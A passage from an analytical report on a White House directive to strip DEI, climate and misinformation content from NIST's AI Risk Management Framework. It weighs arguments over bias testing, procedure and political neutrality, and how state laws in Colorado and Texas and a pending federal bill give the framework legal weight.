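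That example works because there is a true figure to compare the images with. The argument is weaker when people disagree about the right answer. A policing tool trained on arrest records might predict future arrests well and still send officers back to neighbourhoods they had already policed too heavily. Whether the tool is accurate depends on whether it is supposed to predict arrests or crimes. NIST's advice on harmful bias is useful in such cases because it prompts an organisation to ask what the tool is supposed to predict.

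EFF's concern applies to the directive only if NIST treats advice on bias as DEI. If NIST deletes only the named words, its advice on testing for unfair results and on false content will stay.

Supporters can also point to protections elsewhere. At the January hearing, during questions about the chatbot Grok, Kratsios cited an April 2025 White House memo on federal use of AI. He said it tells agencies to protect civil rights and "mitigate any unlawful discrimination". Unlike the AI RMF, which is for everyone, the memo is for federal agencies, so a private employer that wants to test a hiring tool would get little from it. Anti-discrimination law would still apply to that employer.

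### Political direction of a technical agency

Both sides say NIST should be apolitical, but they disagree about who politicized it. Kratsios and Cruz blame the officials who put DEI into the framework, while critics object to the White House choosing which subjects a scientific agency may discuss. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, similarly said that earlier changes at NIST were "pretty much coming straight from the White House", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

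The critics have the better argument about procedure. NIST consulted the public on version 1.0, whereas the White House named subjects for removal without citing a technical fault. If NIST now publishes a draft and answers the comments on it, this objection will be much weaker.

Supporters can fairly say that a long consultation can still produce advice with a political slant. But a guide to risk can't be free of values in the way a voltage measurement can, because whoever writes it has to decide which harms count. Raman seems to accept that standards carry values. He told senators that American leadership in setting them would spread "free markets, private sector, innovation, privacy, freedom of speech", Nextgov/FCW reported. A framework that protected those values and left out equity would still reflect a choice of values, though a different one from the 2023 framework's.

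Cruz also wanted NIST to return to its "non-regulatory function", and Biometric Update said he was warning against a drift into regulation. The framework was never a regulation. At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said people hear the word "standards" and wrongly think of rules, when NIST runs "a voluntary process". She was speaking about NIST's standards work in general, but her point also addresses Cruz's concern about regulation.

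### Conflict with the plan's demand for neutral AI

The plan calls for AI free of "top-down ideological bias". EFF argued that the administration was imposing its own ideology by using federal contracts to change models' output on subjects such as climate and gender. It conceded that the First Amendment lets the government buy services that reflect its own views, but objected that companies would carry the changes into the products they sell to everyone else.

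That argument does not apply directly to the directive, which involves no contracts, but a related one does. The administration has taken a side on all three subjects, so an instruction to avoid them is hard to call neutral. Supporters can reply that leaving the subjects out favours nobody, because NIST would not be telling companies to deny climate change or to hire less diverse teams, and companies could go on doing as they liked.

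The reply is fairly convincing on workforce diversity, where a company can set its own policy without NIST's help. It is less convincing on false content, because agencies that must buy "truth-seeking" models need some way to check a model's answers. The directive would conflict with that need only if NIST went beyond the terms it lists.

### Critics with other priorities

Some prominent critics of the administration's AI policy had other concerns. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said at the January hearing that she supported the plan's broad goals but that it "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Her opening statement focused on the president's attempt to block state AI laws and the government's purchase of stakes in private companies, so these remarks do not make her a critic of the directive.

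Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, defended NIST's funding. She said the proposed 2026 budget would cut it by $325 million and eliminate 500 jobs in the agency's laboratory programme, and warned that this would hinder its AI work. Roll Call reported that a compromise spending bill before the Senate would reject the cut. Because NIST has "just a handful of researchers" on some subjects, according to Stevens, job cuts could matter more than the removal of two mentions of DEI from the framework.

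Civil-rights groups had begun to write their own guidance before the directive existed. Tech Brew (2025) described a June 2025 "Innovation Framework" from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, a project of a long-standing coalition of civil-rights organisations. Kostubh Bagchi, who leads the centre's work, said companies could start using it immediately without waiting for Congress or the White House. The framework gives companies another source of advice if NIST's becomes less comprehensive.

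### Did the directive reverse US policy?

The argument that policy was reversed is strongest on stated aims. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded, made advancing equity and civil rights a principle of federal AI policy. The Commerce Department promoted equity as an aim when it launched the AI RMF, and the White House now wants that aim out of the text.

The directive also followed the new consortium agreement and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the administration had wanted to "reframe" the institute around standards and innovation. These events make it unlikely that the directive was incidental, but they do not show how far NIST will go in carrying it out.

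Against the claim, supporters of continuity can cite the fact that Congress ordered the framework in a law that took effect before Biden became president. Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2024) made the same point when Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an earlier bipartisan bill on the framework. At the January hearing, Babin praised the law as his own committee's work, minutes before he asked how to depoliticise the framework.

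This argument shows only that having a framework was not Biden's idea, so changing the framework does not in itself undo a policy unique to his administration. But NIST itself chose to include GOVERN 3 and the advice on environmental impact while Biden was in office, and removing them would reverse that choice.

The White House also left the framework's structure alone. The directive does not mention the four functions or the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Raman's reference to a "re-released" framework suggests that NIST will keep most of it. NIST had always planned to update the text, so a new edition is not in itself a reversal.

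The administration still supports testing AI. The plan calls for more evaluation of AI systems and for research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that CAISI and the old Safety Institute shared "many of the same functions". In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

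It is unclear whether NIST will keep testing for bias, even if it continues to test AI systems. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Raman about methods for judging AI systems' "reliability, performance, capability, and bias". Raman's answer covered performance and did not mention bias. He may simply have answered in general terms, as he did with many of the senators' questions, but a real reversal would matter most on bias.

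The government has therefore reversed its stated aims, but not the framework's legal basis or the testing programme. Nobody can say whether it has also reversed NIST's advice on bias until the new text appears.

### Where the wording could have legal weight

Changing a voluntary guide matters more when a law rewards people for following it. The clearest example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which has since been repealed and replaced. It was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. Businesses using such systems had to take "reasonable care", which they could show with a risk programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). If NIST had weakened its advice on bias, a business might have met that test while doing less about discrimination.

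Colorado has since removed the link. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not mention NIST or its framework. It requires companies to tell people when automated systems influence important decisions about them and to explain unfavourable results. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the required risk programme, and leaves discrimination to existing statutes.

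The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The older one has had little force. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. A federal court then barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing it, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal to complaints about complexity, pressure from industry and the lawsuit, and does not mention the directive as a cause.

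Texas still gives NIST's work some legal weight. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through an internal review if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile. A revised Profile would therefore become the new benchmark without any action by the Texas legislature. But the directive does not expressly cover the Profile, and Texas also accepts other recognised risk frameworks, so a company could use one of those instead.

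A bill in Congress would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. Lieu introduced it with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, on the day Polis signed Colorado's repeal. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reported that agencies would also have to apply NIST's guidelines when they buy AI, except for national security systems. Beyer called the bill "a natural starting point".

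The official title of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) refers to the framework without a version number. If Congress passed the bill and agencies had to follow the latest edition, NIST's deletions would affect how the government manages AI. The bill is still far from passing. It went to Babin's committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *H.R. 8819* (2026) lists no further action. Lieu and Nunn had sponsored a similar bill in 2024. They sponsored this one ten months after the directive, which suggests they still thought agencies should be required to use the framework, although they may have had the 2023 text in mind.

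It is unknown how many organisations would notice a change. Tech Brew called the framework "widely cited", and its admirers in Congress say it has broad support, but neither gives a number of users. A company can follow the framework without registering or reporting to anyone, and two companies that both claim to follow it may have adopted different parts. A useful survey would ask organisations which outcomes they apply, particularly GOVERN 3 and MEASURE 2.11, and repeat the questions after the revision. Organisations that like the 2023 advice could also keep using it after a new edition is published.
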